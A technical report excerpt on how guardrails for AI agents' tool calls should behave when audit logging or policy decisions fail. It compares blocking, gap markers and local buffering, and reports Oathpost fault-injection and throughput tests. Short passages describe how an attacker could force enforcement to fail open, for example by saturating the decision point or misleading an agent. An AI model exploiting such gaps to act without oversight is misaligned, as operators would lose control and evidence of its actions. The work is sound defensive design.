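|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw, `closed` | Allow | 503, no decision | No |
| Shaw, `open_with_alert` | Allow | 503, no decision | Yes |
| AegisAgent, queue full | Allow | Deny | No |
| A system that saves the record after answering | Allow | Allow | Yes |

Keeping the three apart lets the shop respond to each situation differently.

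| Situation | What the agent tells the customer | What to retry | Whom to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids the refund | The shop cannot approve it | Nothing, unless the facts change | Nobody, unless refusals rise |
| The decision point cannot decide | The shop cannot check it yet | The decision | Whoever runs the missing service |
| The rules allow the refund, but the record cannot be saved | It is on hold and no money has moved | The record, then the refund | Whoever runs the log, urgently |
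| A rule forbids the refund, and the refusal cannot be saved | The shop cannot approve it | Only the record | Whoever runs the log |

A retry needs an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts so that the server recognises a repeated request. Shaw's client retries at most twice, and only if it could not connect or the server returned an error. It does not retry after a timeout, because the decision point may already have recorded a decision.

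### Blocking the action

The case for blocking starts with the risk that a crash will erase the record of a refund already paid. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that every system that answers before a durable write runs this risk: "No queue, detached task, or cryptographic proof removes this trade-off."

Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt to the caller, marked `durable=true` only after the operating system has confirmed the write. In a faster mode, the receipt is marked `durable=false`. An enforcement point could use that field to release an order lookup immediately but hold a refund.

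If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting new decisions. It numbers its records consecutively, so continuing after a failed write would leave a gap that the recovery program would have to hide or reject. The shop's log would have no gaps, but one failed write would stop every refund until someone restarted the system.

Arslan calls the same position "evidence before effect" and argues that logs written alongside an action tend to fail when an auditor most needs them. The process may have crashed between acting and logging, or a planted instruction may have taken it over. Janus therefore holds each approved action in an outbox until its record is durable.

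The outbox cannot hold every step. Janus sorts steps into five classes: those with no outside effect, those the agent can reverse, those it can compensate for with another action, irreversible steps that the outbox can hold, and irreversible steps that take effect as soon as the tool returns. The hold also works only for tools connected through MCP. With Janus's Python library, the client program must itself wait for the record before it acts.

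Blocking suits refunds because a refund can usually wait, while nobody can later recreate the evidence for an unrecorded one. However, the agent can't issue refunds when the log is unavailable. If the log is available 99.9 percent of the time, refunds stop for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, even if everything else works.

### Running the action and marking the gap

Under `open_with_alert`, Shaw's client writes a gap marker before it runs the call. This is a record that the call ran without a decision. The client flushes the marker to its local disk first and delivers it to the central system later. For the refund, a marker might contain:

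```json
{
  "type": "UNGOVERNED_ACTION",
  "operation_id": "refund-7731-1",
  "time": "2026-12-05T11:58:04Z",
  "tool": "refund",
  "arguments_hash": "hmac:9b40...",
  "reason": "decision point returned 503"
}
```

The best argument for this approach is that customers get served and the auditor still learns what is missing. The marker gives Dana a specific refund to review the next morning.

In Shaw's design, however, when a call fails open, the rule is not enforced and no record is written. The 503 response doesn't include the policy decision, so the client cannot tell whether a refund is within the limit, and a 5,000-dollar refund would run just as a 450-dollar one would. This does little extra harm for an agent in observation mode, whose calls run regardless of the policy decision. But `open_with_alert` is also the default, so an agent that is supposed to obey the policy fails open too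 unless someone has changed its setting. An organisation can make its default stricter for a particular role but not looser.

The shop could avoid this by having the decision point return the verdict with a warning that the record could not be written. The enforcement point would then write a marker and run only the calls the policy allowed. If the decision point could not reach a verdict, the refund would wait.

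Gap markers also need storage that does not fail together with the main log, and the agent must not be able to edit them. If the client cannot save the marker either, it should refuse the refund. Shaw's tests did not include a client crash, so they do not show whether the markers survive one.

### Running the action and losing the log entry

Some systems are designed to keep working when logging fails. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's software sends requests to language models. The gateway rejects requests if access control or data protection fails, but "observability fails open", meaning that requests continue as usual if the metrics service stops. This is meant to prevent a monitoring outage from disrupting everything that relies on the gateway, including the work of more than 12,000 developers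 and live telephone calls.

PayPal's gateway controls which models a program may use, while a separate system controls tools. The argument does not apply unchanged to tools, because a metric lost at the gateway might leave a chart incomplete, but losing the decision record for a refund leaves a payment that nobody can explain.

The program for recording agent runs in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) takes a similar approach. If it fails to save an event, it logs the error and lets the agent continue. Recording can disturb an agent's work by accident, which is a good reason to keep recording errors away from the agent. For example, one of NovaFabric's recording hooks used to read the whole of a streamed reply to measure its size, so the agent received nothing until the stream had ended.

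NovaFabric counts dropped records in a health file, and the hashes that protect the rest of the recording also cover that file. An auditor can see how many events are missing but not what they were, such as whether one was a refund. An optional strict mode refuses to start overlapping recordings, but it does not block every action that lacks a record.

Arslan presents NovaFabric as the opposite of evidence before effect. The two systems differ largely because Janus decides whether a payment may go out, whereas NovaFabric mainly preserves runs so that people can inspect and replay them. The shop could use both approaches, blocking a refund if the decision record is missing but allowing it if only the recording of the agent's full conversation is missing.

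### Writing locally and forwarding later

Often logging fails only because a remote server is unreachable. The enforcement point can then save the record on its own disk, let the action proceed, and forward the record when the server is reachable again.

PayPal's gateway began saving usage records to disk after losing data. It originally queued the records in memory and sent them from there. Sasidharan and colleagues found that records disappeared without warning when the queue was full, the sender ran out of retries, a server shut down, or a client disconnected early. The Envoy proxy now writes each record to an access log on disk, where the record stays until another program has sent it to the central store. That program may send a record twice, so the database removes duplicates using an identifier that clients cannot choose.

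This made the loss small but did not eliminate it. Envoy writes its buffered entries every few seconds, so a crash can lose the last few seconds of entries, and if the whole machine fails, entries not yet shipped can be lost too. That is acceptable for usage records. For refunds, the shop would have to flush each record to disk before releasing the money, as Beshane's durable modes do.

A local store also has two problems that a central log would solve. Whoever controls the machine can delete records before they are sent elsewhere. Also, two disconnected gateways cannot share a running total, so under a daily budget of 2,000 dollars, each might allow the same customer four refunds of 450 dollars, for a combined 3,600. One remedy for the second problem is to give each gateway a fixed share of the budget to use while it is cut off.

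### What older standards do about a full log

Operators of government and military computers faced the same choice long before AI agents. Control AU-5 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, covers failures of audit logging. The basic control requires an organisation to alert named people within a set time and take whatever further action it has chosen. NIST's examples include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records and stopping logging, but an organisation may decide the alert is enough.

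Five optional enhancements add to this:

- **AU-5(1):** a warning when log storage reaches a set percentage of its capacity.
- **AU-5(2):** real-time alerts for specified failures.
- **AU-5(3):** limits on network traffic, so that traffic above a threshold is rejected or delayed.
- **AU-5(4):** a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way to log exists.
- **AU-5(5):** a second way to log if the first one fails.

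NIST's baseline for high-impact systems includes the storage warning and the real-time alerts, but not the shutdown. Even for these systems, blocking is an option the organisation has to select.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, gives product designers a similar choice. When the audit trail is full, a product can ignore new auditable events, overwrite the oldest records, or prevent auditable events except those caused by an authorised user with special rights. The exception is needed so that someone can log in and make space.

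Windows has a security setting called "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits". After such a shutdown, only administrators can log on until one of them resets the setting. On Linux, the audit daemon writes the audit log and can be configured to respond to a full disk by ignoring the problem, sending a warning, deleting old logs, suspending logging, switching to single-user mode or halting the machine. A separate kernel setting determines whether a failure inside the audit system itself is silently ignored, prints a warning (the default) or crashes the machine immediately.

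These settings stop a whole machine because an operating system has little information about the importance of each action. An enforcement point can identify which tool the agent is trying to use, so it can block refunds and allow other calls.

### Where the internet drafts disagree

The drafts submitted to the IETF share no rule for what to do when the record cannot be written. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) requires the enforcement point for high-risk actions to fail closed when it is uncertain and to tie every decision to a receipt.

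Shaw reviews several other approaches. The November revision of Sharif's log format requires a record before a high-risk action or a refusal. A draft by Gruszka requires the system to mark an approval as used, and save that change, before it releases an "allow". Liu and Ni, by contrast, hold that hooks that only observe should generally fail open. Gomes Marques (2026) defines a type of evidence, `unsigned_gap`, for when the signing service is down.

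Some of this disagreement disappears once it is clear which kind of component is meant. Letting a refund run during an outage removes protection if an enforcement point fails open, but not if the component is a hook that only observes, since that hook cannot stop a refund in normal operation either. B therefore requires each record to state whether the component that made the decision also enforces it. If the component only advises, the refund may still have gone out after a recorded "deny".

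The drafts still differ on what to do when an enforcement point could hold an action but the operator would rather release it. No draft can set one rule for every organization, because the right choice depends on the possible consequences of an unrecorded action.

### Choosing by the risk of the action

Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes to grade the assurance required before an action by its risk. For a missing record, a simple version of the rule is to block a call if:

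q × L > D

Here *q* is the chance that the missing record leads to a loss, *L* is the size of that loss, and *D* is the cost of delaying the call. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Refund of 450 dollars | Looking up the opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the missing record causes a loss (*q*) | 2% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Size of the loss (*L*) | 500 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Expected harm (*q* × *L*) | 10 dollars | 0.0001 dollars |
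| Cost of a ten-minute delay (*D*) | 1 dollar | 0.20 dollars |
| Result | Block | Run |

The 500 dollars are the refund plus 50 dollars of staff time to investigate it. The delay costs money because some customers complain and others who cannot find out the opening hours may shop elsewhere.

A gap marker can make it cheaper to run the refund than to delay it for ten minutes. If the policy has already allowed the payment, and a durable marker shows who received it and when, the expected harm of running the refund might fall from 10 dollars to 50 cents.

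The length of the outage matters too. If every ten minutes of delay costs another dollar, then after 100 minutes the delay has cost as much as the expected harm of an unmarked refund. At that point, Dana could start paying urgent refunds by hand and recording them on paper.

Some systems already apply different rules to different calls. Tracekit, an audit system that Shaw reviews, sets a fail mode for each class of tool. If its signing service is unreachable, it blocks one class of tools and lets another run, and the service later signs a record of the gap. AegisAgent lets low-risk reads continue when its event queue is full. But if the gateway's database fails while saving the decision, the client treats the resulting error as a denial, even for a read.

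A rule that exempts reads from the queue check depends on correct labels. In AegisAgent, the calling program uses the `mutates_state` field to state whether a call changes anything. A developer who marks a low-risk write as a read would exempt it from the check. The shop should keep these labels in the gateway's own list of tools, where neither the agent nor the caller can change them.

Reading data can also cause harm. The shop's opening hours are public, but looking up customers' orders reveals names and addresses. If those lookups continued without records, someone could copy thousands of addresses, and the shop would not know which customers to warn.

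### When an attacker causes the outage

The calculation assumed that outages happen by chance. If an attacker causes one, the calls made during it are no longer typical.

Suppose half the refunds during such an outage are fraudulent. The chance of a loss rises from 2 to 50 percent, so the expected loss on each 500-dollar refund rises from 10 to 250 dollars. A gap marker helps much less than before, because knowing where the money went does not recover it.

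The attacker's gain also depends on what fails open. If the policy check still works, the attacker can get only refunds that the rules allow, although the shop will have less evidence for tracing them. If the check fails along with the record, the 500-dollar limit no longer applies, and the expected harm from each 5,000-dollar refund is at least 2,500 dollars.

An attacker may be able to stop the log without breaking anything. Each worker process in Shaw's system accepts at most 64 decision requests at once and answers any further request with a 503, which looks the same to the client as an outage. Someone who could keep a worker that busy might cause calls under `open_with_alert` to run unchecked. Shaw describes the limit but did not test it as an attack.

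Failing closed lets an attacker stop the shop's refunds by stopping the log. Zhu and Wang accept this kind of risk in their design for checking an agent's subgoals, where denial of service remains possible because missing evidence blocks the work. Microsoft gives a similar warning about the Windows shutdown setting. The setting prevents people from denying what they did, but anyone who can flood the security log may be able to force the server to shut down, and the sudden stop can damage data.

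A deliberate outage strengthens the case for treating the two calls differently. With the same invented costs, an eight-hour attack would cost the shop at most 48 dollars for each delayed refund, well below the expected harm of 250 dollars from letting one through. The shop should therefore still block refunds. It should allow lookups of its opening hours, because an attacker gains nothing from making them without a record, and blocking 20,000 of them at 20 cents each would cost 4,000 dollars.

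The attack is also a reason not to switch to fail-open automatically after 100 minutes, because an attacker who learned of the rule would keep the outage going longer than that.

The shop can make the outage harder to cause by reserving log space for refunds, so that a flood of lookups cannot use it up, and by storing only a hash of each long message. AegisAgent limits each customer organisation's requests, partly to stop a runaway agent from overwhelming its own audit trail. The shop would also need limits per chat or per customer, or one attacker could use up the allowance for everyone.

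### When the decision lacks a fact

Sometimes the log works but a fact needed for the decision is missing, such as how much the customer has already received today. The shop can refuse, ask a person, use an older value, or decide without it.

Before choosing, the decision point can check whether the missing fact could change the decision. Suppose the customer's last saved refund total is 900 dollars, the daily budget is 2,000 dollars, and at most one later refund, of up to 500 dollars, may be missing from the record. The true total is then between 900 and 1,400 dollars. A new refund of 450 dollars would bring it to at most 1,850 dollars, so the rule allows the refund even though the exact total is unknown. If two such refunds may be missing, the new total could be as high as 2,350 dollars, and the decision point cannot determine whether the refund is within budget.

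Shaw's system refuses the call in this situation if the role enforces the policy and its fail mode is `closed`. For other roles, it sets the missing counters to zero and decides without them. The record lists the affected rules as `NOT_APPLICABLE` with the note "not evaluated", so an auditor will not mistake them for rules that the call passed.

That note keeps the record accurate, but a spending counter set to zero allows the most spending. A customer's tenth refund is then treated as the first. Deciding without a fact is reasonable for an agent under observation or for a rule that only adds a warning, but a rule that protects money should not restart its count from zero because a server has stopped.

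Asking Dana helps only if she can find out what the system could not. She may be able to open the payment service and add up the day's refunds herself. If the payment service is down too, her approval would be a guess, and the system should tell her which fact is missing. AegisAgent asks for human approval when the source of an instruction is unknown and the call would change something. It refuses the call if the source is known to be untrusted.

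An older value can be safe to use if that value changes slowly. When PayPal's gateway cannot load a new version of its policy, it keeps using the last good one. If the shop lowers its refund limit from 500 to 300 dollars at noon, the new limit might not take effect until the loading problem is fixed. The shop could set a maximum age for the old policy and block refunds after that. The record should also include how old the policy was.

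### Emergency access and actions that must not wait

A system that blocks actions it cannot record must still let in the people who repair it. The Common Criteria's exception for a user with special rights allows this. Similarly, the US health privacy rules known as HIPAA require hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining patient data in an emergency. Security engineers call such access "break-glass", after the alarm behind a pane of glass.

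At the shop, the emergency route could be a normally locked account that two employees have to open together. It would expire after an hour, alert people outside the support team, and require a written reason, on paper if necessary. The agent should have no access to it. Otherwise, anyone able to stop the log and mislead the agent could also open the account.

The system should carry out any action that reduces the agent's power without waiting for the log, and keep trying to save the record afterwards. If Dana revokes the agent's token because it is sending refunds to a stranger, the revocation must take effect even if the disk is full. The same applies to refusing a call, so a logging obligation attached to a denial can be dangerous if a failed write could block the denial.

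Stopping halfway can also do harm. Suppose the agent cancels a customer's order and the log fails before it can refund the payment. The customer has paid for an order that won't arrive, and if undoing the cancellation also requires a record, the agent can't do that either. Before the agent starts, the shop can reserve log space for every step, including the steps that undo others. PayPal has a similar problem with telephone calls when it updates its gateway. Sasidharan and colleagues keep an old server running for up to an hour so that calls in progress can finish.

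For equipment, the safe choice depends on which state is dangerous. If an agent in the warehouse detects that a battery charger is overheating, it should switch the charger off even if nobody can record the decision. But switching off a freezer full of medicine could ruin the contents. The people responsible for the equipment therefore have to list in advance the actions allowed without a record, with exact arguments. An exemption for "switch off charger 3" gives a misled agent far less room to do harm than one for "any emergency action".

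## Fault tests and the cost of recording before answering

Blocking every refund that the system cannot record makes sense only if records survive real faults and saving them before answering does not slow the agent too much. Shaw tested both conditions on the decision point of Oathpost, a product that checks agents' tool calls.

### Seven steps to an answer

The decision point handles each tool call in this order.

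1. It checks that it has the same policy version as OPA, one of its two policy engines.
2. It reads the running counts from Redis.
3. It identifies what the call would act on and looks up the tool in PostgreSQL, the main database.
4. It evaluates the policy in both engines and compares the results.
5. It checks delegations, approvals, the agent's budget and any kill switches, which are flags that let an operator stop an agent or a tool at once.
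6. It appends the record to the hash chain and commits, which tells the database to make the change permanent.
7. It builds the answer and sends it.

A failure in the first six steps produces the 503 error and no decision. A failure after step 6 leaves a record of a decision that the client never received. The design allows this because a role that fails closed refuses the call in that case.

### Five properties of a complete record

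Shaw defines completeness by five properties. In the formulas, R is the set of requests clients sent, C is the chain, and D is the set of decision records in C. Each request r carries a unique identifier op(r), which the decision point copies into the record. For a request r, out(r) is the outcome and told(r) is the answer the client received. For a record e, eff(e) is the answer that took effect according to that record. The sign # means "the number of", ∀ "for every", ∃ "there is", ∨ "or" and ⇒ "implies".

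| Property | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recorded | If a client received decision e, the chain holds e exactly once, with the same identifier and answer | out(r) = decision(e) ⇒ #{x ∈ C : x = e} = 1 ∧ op(e) = op(r) ∧ eff(e) = told(r) |
| Single record | No request has more than one decision record | ∀r ∈ R: #{e ∈ D : op(e) = op(r)} ≤ 1 |
| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent | ∀e ∈ D ∃r ∈ R: op(e) = op(r) |
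| Chain intact | The numbering has no gaps and every hash matches | verify(C) = true |
| Fail mode honoured (enforcing role, `closed`) | A call runs only after the client has received a recorded "allow" | ran(r) ⇒ out(r) = decision(e) ∧ eff(e) = allow |
| Fail mode honoured (observing role, `open_with_alert`) | A call that runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker | ran(r) ⇒ (∃e ∈ D: op(e) = op(r)) ∨ gap(r) |

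A chain that has lost its newest records can still pass the fourth test. Checking the first property reveals the loss, but this requires a list, kept outside the system, of what each client was told.

### Thirteen faults and an outside checker

Shaw's test client kept such a list. It sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds without waiting for replies, so a stalled server could not slow the test down and hide the delay. A fault lasted from the 20-second mark to the 40-second mark. Half the requests were permitted calls by an enforcing role set to `closed`. The other half broke the policy but came from an observing role, whose calls run anyway.

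| Part of the system | Faults |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Orderly shutdown; crash; freeze |
| Network between the decision point and PostgreSQL | Interruption, after which the held data arrives; interruption that ends in broken connections; delay of 50 milliseconds each way; delay of 250 milliseconds each way |
| Storage for the records | Full disk |
| Decision point | Three crashes, each followed by an immediate restart |
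| OPA | Crash; freeze |
| Redis | Crash; freeze |

Each of the 13 fault tests ran five times, as did a test with no fault, for a total of 70 runs. After each run, Shaw killed the decision point so that it could not save anything more. A checker then read the chain directly from the database and matched every request with its records by identifier. Three separate programs verified the hashes or the numbering. One of them used an exported copy and had no access to the database.

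### No missing decisions, but many late ones

The clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 errors with status 503. The other 1,668 requests got no answer. The checker found every returned decision in the chain exactly once. No request had two records, every record matched a request, and all 70 chains passed verification.

The table shows some of the conditions, and each row totals five runs. "Late" means more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's own client library would have timed out. The test client waited up to ten seconds.

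| Condition | Decisions received | 503 errors | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Late decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL crash | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| PostgreSQL freeze | 8,536 | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Delay of 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Full disk | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point crashes | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
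| Redis crash | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

The 287 recorded but unanswered requests came mostly from slow or frozen connections to the database. While PostgreSQL was frozen, its own time limits did not work because nothing was running to enforce them. Requests already inside a transaction waited, and some committed after the freeze, when the client had stopped waiting. When the decision point itself crashed, four requests were left committed but unanswered.

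Of all decisions, 4,548 (3.6 percent) arrived late, and nearly half of these came from the two Redis faults. The decision point still answered the observing role without the missing counts, but each attempt to reach Redis took a second to time out. Most of the other late decisions followed database faults or restarts.

The full disk caused the cleanest failure. The decision point kept answering for a few seconds until it had used the last 512 kilobytes, then refused every request. Service returned within about a second of Shaw freeing the space.

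The tests found no missing decision among 125,112, but that total overstates the strength of the evidence. Records are most at risk in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault, so Shaw counts fault events rather than decisions, and most types of fault were tested only five times. If a fault lost a record in 45 percent of runs, five runs would still lose none about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

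The test client also never resent a request, although retries are the most likely source of duplicate records. In one case, the record of an "allow" survived a database crash, but the decision point lost its connection before it received confirmation of the commit and returned a 503. From reading the code, Shaw concludes that a retry after such an error would create a second record despite the idempotency key, because the system stores the key's result in a separate transaction after appending the record. Storing the record and the result in one transaction would fix this.

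### The same order without a durable write

A checker that finds no lost records might be unable to detect them, so Shaw repeated the PostgreSQL crash with a setting that should lose records.

PostgreSQL writes each change to a write-ahead log, which it uses to recover after a crash. By default, a commit returns only after PostgreSQL flushes this log to disk. With asynchronous commit, it returns earlier, while the newest part of the log may still be in memory. If PostgreSQL crashes just after the agent issues a refund, the unflushed part of the log is lost, along with the refund's record. The pointer to the newest record was updated in the same transaction, so it also reverts to its earlier value, and the next record continues the chain from there.

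In five runs with asynchronous commit, seven decisions that clients had already received were missing from the chain, at least one in every run. The clients had received them between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after Shaw issued the kill command. All five chains still passed verification. Five runs with the durable setting lost no decisions. If the setting made no difference, the chance that the five runs with losses would all be the asynchronous ones is 1 in 252.

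Both versions recorded the decision before answering, so the order of the steps cannot explain the difference. Recording first protects the evidence only if the data is on disk before the answer is sent. The PostgreSQL manual calls the lost transactions "allegedly-committed" and says the database looks as if they had been cleanly aborted, which is why the chain has no visible break. Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a copy of another page of the manual, advises against asynchronous commit when a client will take outside action that relies on the transaction being preserved. Paying a refund after an "allow" is such an action.

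The default setting still depends on the hardware. According to the PostgreSQL manual, many solid-state drives by default ignore commands to flush their cache. Shaw killed the database program but never cut the power, and *ZeroGate*, a 2026 design for an agent gate, states that process-kill tests cannot replace power-loss tests. A log copied to a second machine can also lack acknowledged writes. When Arslan killed the main copy of Janus during writes and switched to the standby, one acknowledged write in 40 was missing, but the log still passed verification.

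### Testing the client library

The fault runs show what the decision point returned, not what an application did with it. To test the fifth property, Shaw wrapped a tool in Oathpost's client library and made 17,810 calls over 20 runs. PostgreSQL, the decision point or Redis crashed in 15 runs, and the other five had no fault.

The checker found no violations. The enforcing role, set to `closed`, had 364 calls refused, and every one of its calls that ran had a recorded "allow". Every call by the observing role ran and left a decision record, a gap marker or both.

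During the Redis crash, 65 of the observing role's calls left both a gap marker and a decision record. For each call, the decision point took more than two seconds, so the library stopped waiting, wrote a gap marker and ran the call. The decision point then finished and recorded a decision for the same call. Both records are true, but an auditor who adds up calls with and without a decision would count these 65 twice.

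Oathpost defaults to `open_with_alert`, so even a shop that writes a strict refund policy does not get the tested protection until it switches the role to `closed`.

Shaw built both the system and the checker, and the asynchronous test shows only that the checker can detect a missing answer. Nobody has shown that it would detect a duplicate, a phantom record or a broken chain. Others can recount the results from the published data, but they cannot recompute the hashes because the data omit the chains. The tests covered only accidental faults, one at a time, on a single laptop, with no attacker deleting records. The enforcing role never made a forbidden call, so the runs do not show whether refusals under a rule survive a fault.

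### Why one chain stops at 77 records a second

Each organisation that uses Oathpost, such as the shop, has its own chain. A new record needs the hash of the one before it, so two programs cannot extend the same chain at once. The decision point enforces this with a lock on the database row that points to the newest record.

1. It takes the lock.
2. It checks that the record is not already in the chain.
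3. It computes the new hash.
4. It inserts the record.
5. It updates the pointer and commits, which releases the lock.

Shaw measured these steps without the rest of the decision.

| Programs writing | Chains | Records per second | Median time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 56 | 15.6 ms |
| 4 | 1 | 82 | 45.7 ms |
| 16 | 1 | 77 | 196.3 ms |
| 16 | 16 | 215 | 71.1 ms |

Adding writers to one chain mostly lengthens the queue. If the lock is in constant use and 77 records pass through it each second, each record holds it for:

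1,000 ms ÷ 77 ≈ 13.0 ms

With asynchronous commit, the rate rose to 96 a second, or about 10.4 milliseconds each, so waiting for the disk accounts for roughly 2.5 milliseconds. Four exchanges with the database, at 1.11 milliseconds each, account for about 4.5 milliseconds. Shaw did not time the remaining 6 milliseconds separately but suspects that most of it is spent preparing and hashing the record.

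A more distant database makes every exchange slower while the lock is held. If each exchange takes *d* milliseconds longer, the limit per chain is approximately:

records per second = 1,000 ÷ (13.0 + 4*d*)

| Extra time per exchange | Lock held for | Calculated limit | Decisions delivered in Shaw's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 13 ms | 77 per second | – |
| 3 ms | 25 ms | 40 per second | Not tested |
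| 100 ms | 413 ms | 2.4 per second | 1.09 per second |
| 500 ms | 2,013 ms | 0.5 per second | 0.12 per second |

The last two rows are the faults with a delay of 50 and 250 milliseconds each way. The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, partly because the formula leaves out the exchange for the commit, and partly because the system refuses requests that wait more than two seconds for the lock. The middle row matters most in practice, because moving the database to another data centre a few milliseconds away could halve the limit.

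At 20 decisions a second, the complete decision point took a median of 28 milliseconds to answer, and appending the record took 45 percent of the server's time. One organisation could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second with 99 percent of answers returned within half a second, but this ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions on a laptop that was also doing other work. Four organisations, each with its own decision point, together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

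Asynchronous commit raised the speed only from 58.5 to 59.6, well within the variation between repetitions. On this machine, giving up durability would have made the shop lose records, as in the control test, with almost no gain in speed.

Few companies would reach the limit of 58.5 decisions a second. That rate is enough for about 290 agents working at once if each makes a tool call every five seconds. A company with thousands of agents on one chain would have to split the chain or hold the lock for less time.

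### Beshane's much larger gap

Beshane measured a far larger slowdown from durable recording than Shaw did. With four threads and requests of about 2,000 bytes, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it only buffered the records, and about 242 when it flushed each one to disk. The median time per request rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. In Shaw's append test, the durable setting reduced the rate only from 96 to 77.

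The two systems have different bottlenecks. Beshane's prototype applies one simple text-matching policy, signs a receipt and appends to a local file, so the flush causes nearly all of its delay. At 242 requests a second, each flush takes about 4 milliseconds. More threads did not help, because only one record can be written at a time. The median wait rose from 4 milliseconds with one thread to 16 with four and 32 with eight. Oathpost's flush was probably shorter, but its database exchanges and hashing take several times as long as the flush.

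It would therefore be wrong to conclude from 242 and 77 that Beshane's design is three times as fast.

| | Shaw | Beshane |
|---|---|---|
| Work measured | An append to a database, or a complete decision | A small policy check, a signature and an append to a local file |
| Records kept in order | Within each organisation | Across the whole system |
| Machine | Windows laptop with the database in a virtual machine | Apple M4 Pro |
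| Load | Fixed timetable for complete decisions | Each thread waits for a reply before sending again |
| Faults during the measurements | 13 kinds, in separate runs | None |

Flush time also varies widely between storage devices. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Group Commit Self-Clocks*, measured 0.90 milliseconds on one type of Amazon cloud storage and 0.036 milliseconds on another. On Shaw's laptop, flushing a line to an ordinary file outside the virtual machine that held the database took 0.09 milliseconds.

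Janus added a median of 5.4 milliseconds per step when handling one step at a time and 66 milliseconds when handling 256 at once, mostly because each decision waits for the program to catch up on reading the log. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, found that durable authorization and logging roughly halved throughput compared with a version that kept nothing on disk. A shop would have to measure the slowdown with its own database and storage before deciding that durable records are too slow.

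### Sharing one flush among many records

Shaw proposes two ways to raise the limit while still answering only after a durable write, but tests neither. One is to do all the work under the lock in a single exchange with the database. The other is group commit, a technique from the 1980s in which several records share one flush.

PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* describes how this works for ordinary transactions. One process becomes the leader and flushes the log, including the records of the processes queued behind it. Oathpost cannot benefit from this within a single chain because it holds the lock until the commit finishes, so the next record does not exist yet when the flush begins. Shaw proposes that the decision point compute the hash while holding the lock, release the lock, and then wait for a shared flush before answering.

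Based on the measured parts, taking the flush out of the lock would shorten the lock to about 10.4 milliseconds, as asynchronous commit did, and raise the limit from 77 to about 96 records a second. Also replacing four exchanges with one would save another 3.3 milliseconds, shortening the lock to about 7 milliseconds and raising the limit to around 140 records a second. Group commit alone would therefore help only modestly on this laptop.

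It can help much more where the flush takes most of the time. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested a gate for agents' actions that writes each record to a local log and replies only after the flush that includes that record.

| Clients at once | Actions admitted per second | Average records per flush |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | – |
| 8 | 715 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 2,397 | 26.6 |
| 128 | 11,984 | 116.4 |

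A single client gained nothing because there were no other clients to share a flush with. With 128 clients, the median wait was still only about 7 milliseconds.

Group commit can work well without a carefully chosen waiting time to let records gather before each flush. The system can instead start a new flush as soon as the last one ends and include whatever has arrived in the meantime. In simulations by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, where each client waited for its last commit before sending another, this rule came within about 0.1 percent of the best timer. PostgreSQL follows much the same rule by default.

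### Sending the deadline with the request

Even with faster writes, the decision point would record decisions for clients that have already given up. Shaw's untested remedy is deadline propagation, in which the client sends its deadline with the request. If the deadline passes before the append commits, the decision point returns a 503 and records nothing.

gRPC, a framework for calls between programs, already passes deadlines on in this way. If a client allows two seconds and the first server uses half a second, that server gives the next one 1.5 seconds. Sending the time left, and not a time of day, avoids errors when the machines' clocks differ. The server's code must cooperate, however. gRPC generally cannot interrupt it, so a long-running handler has to check whether the client has cancelled.

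If a refund request waits three seconds for a database connection, the check before the append would prevent the late record. It would probably also have prevented many of the 65 double records, because the decision point was still processing those calls when the client stopped waiting.

The check cannot help once the commit has started. If 50 milliseconds remain when the decision point sends the commit, and the flush or the reply takes 60, the chain will contain an "allow" that arrived too late. The gRPC documentation describes the same problem for any call between two programs, where each determines independently whether the call succeeded and their results can differ.

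## Telling a decided action from an executed one

The same uncertainty arises between the shop's gateway and the payment service. Suppose the decision point allows the 450-dollar refund and saves the record. The gateway sends the refund to the payment service, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The record would contain the same "allow" if the refund had never left the gateway. It doesn't even prove that the gateway received the decision, because the decision point's reply can get lost after the record is saved.

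### Where the refund might be

| State of the refund | Retry without a key | Retry with the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | Pays once | Pays once |
| Sent, but not carried out | Pays once | Pays once, or returns a stored error |
| Sent and still in progress | Pays twice | Pays once |
| Carried out, but the reply was lost | Pays twice | Returns the original result |
| Carried out and recorded | Pays twice, unless the gateway checks its records | Returns the original result |

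The table assumes that the payment service does not compare refunds with the original payment. A service that makes this comparison would reject a second full refund, but it might still pay a 100-dollar partial refund twice.

The gateway gets the same timeout in each of the first four states. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three harmful responses. If the gateway sends the refund again, it may pay twice. If it treats the refund as successful, the customer may never get the money. If it charges the customer's card to undo the refund, the customer may be charged for a refund they never received.

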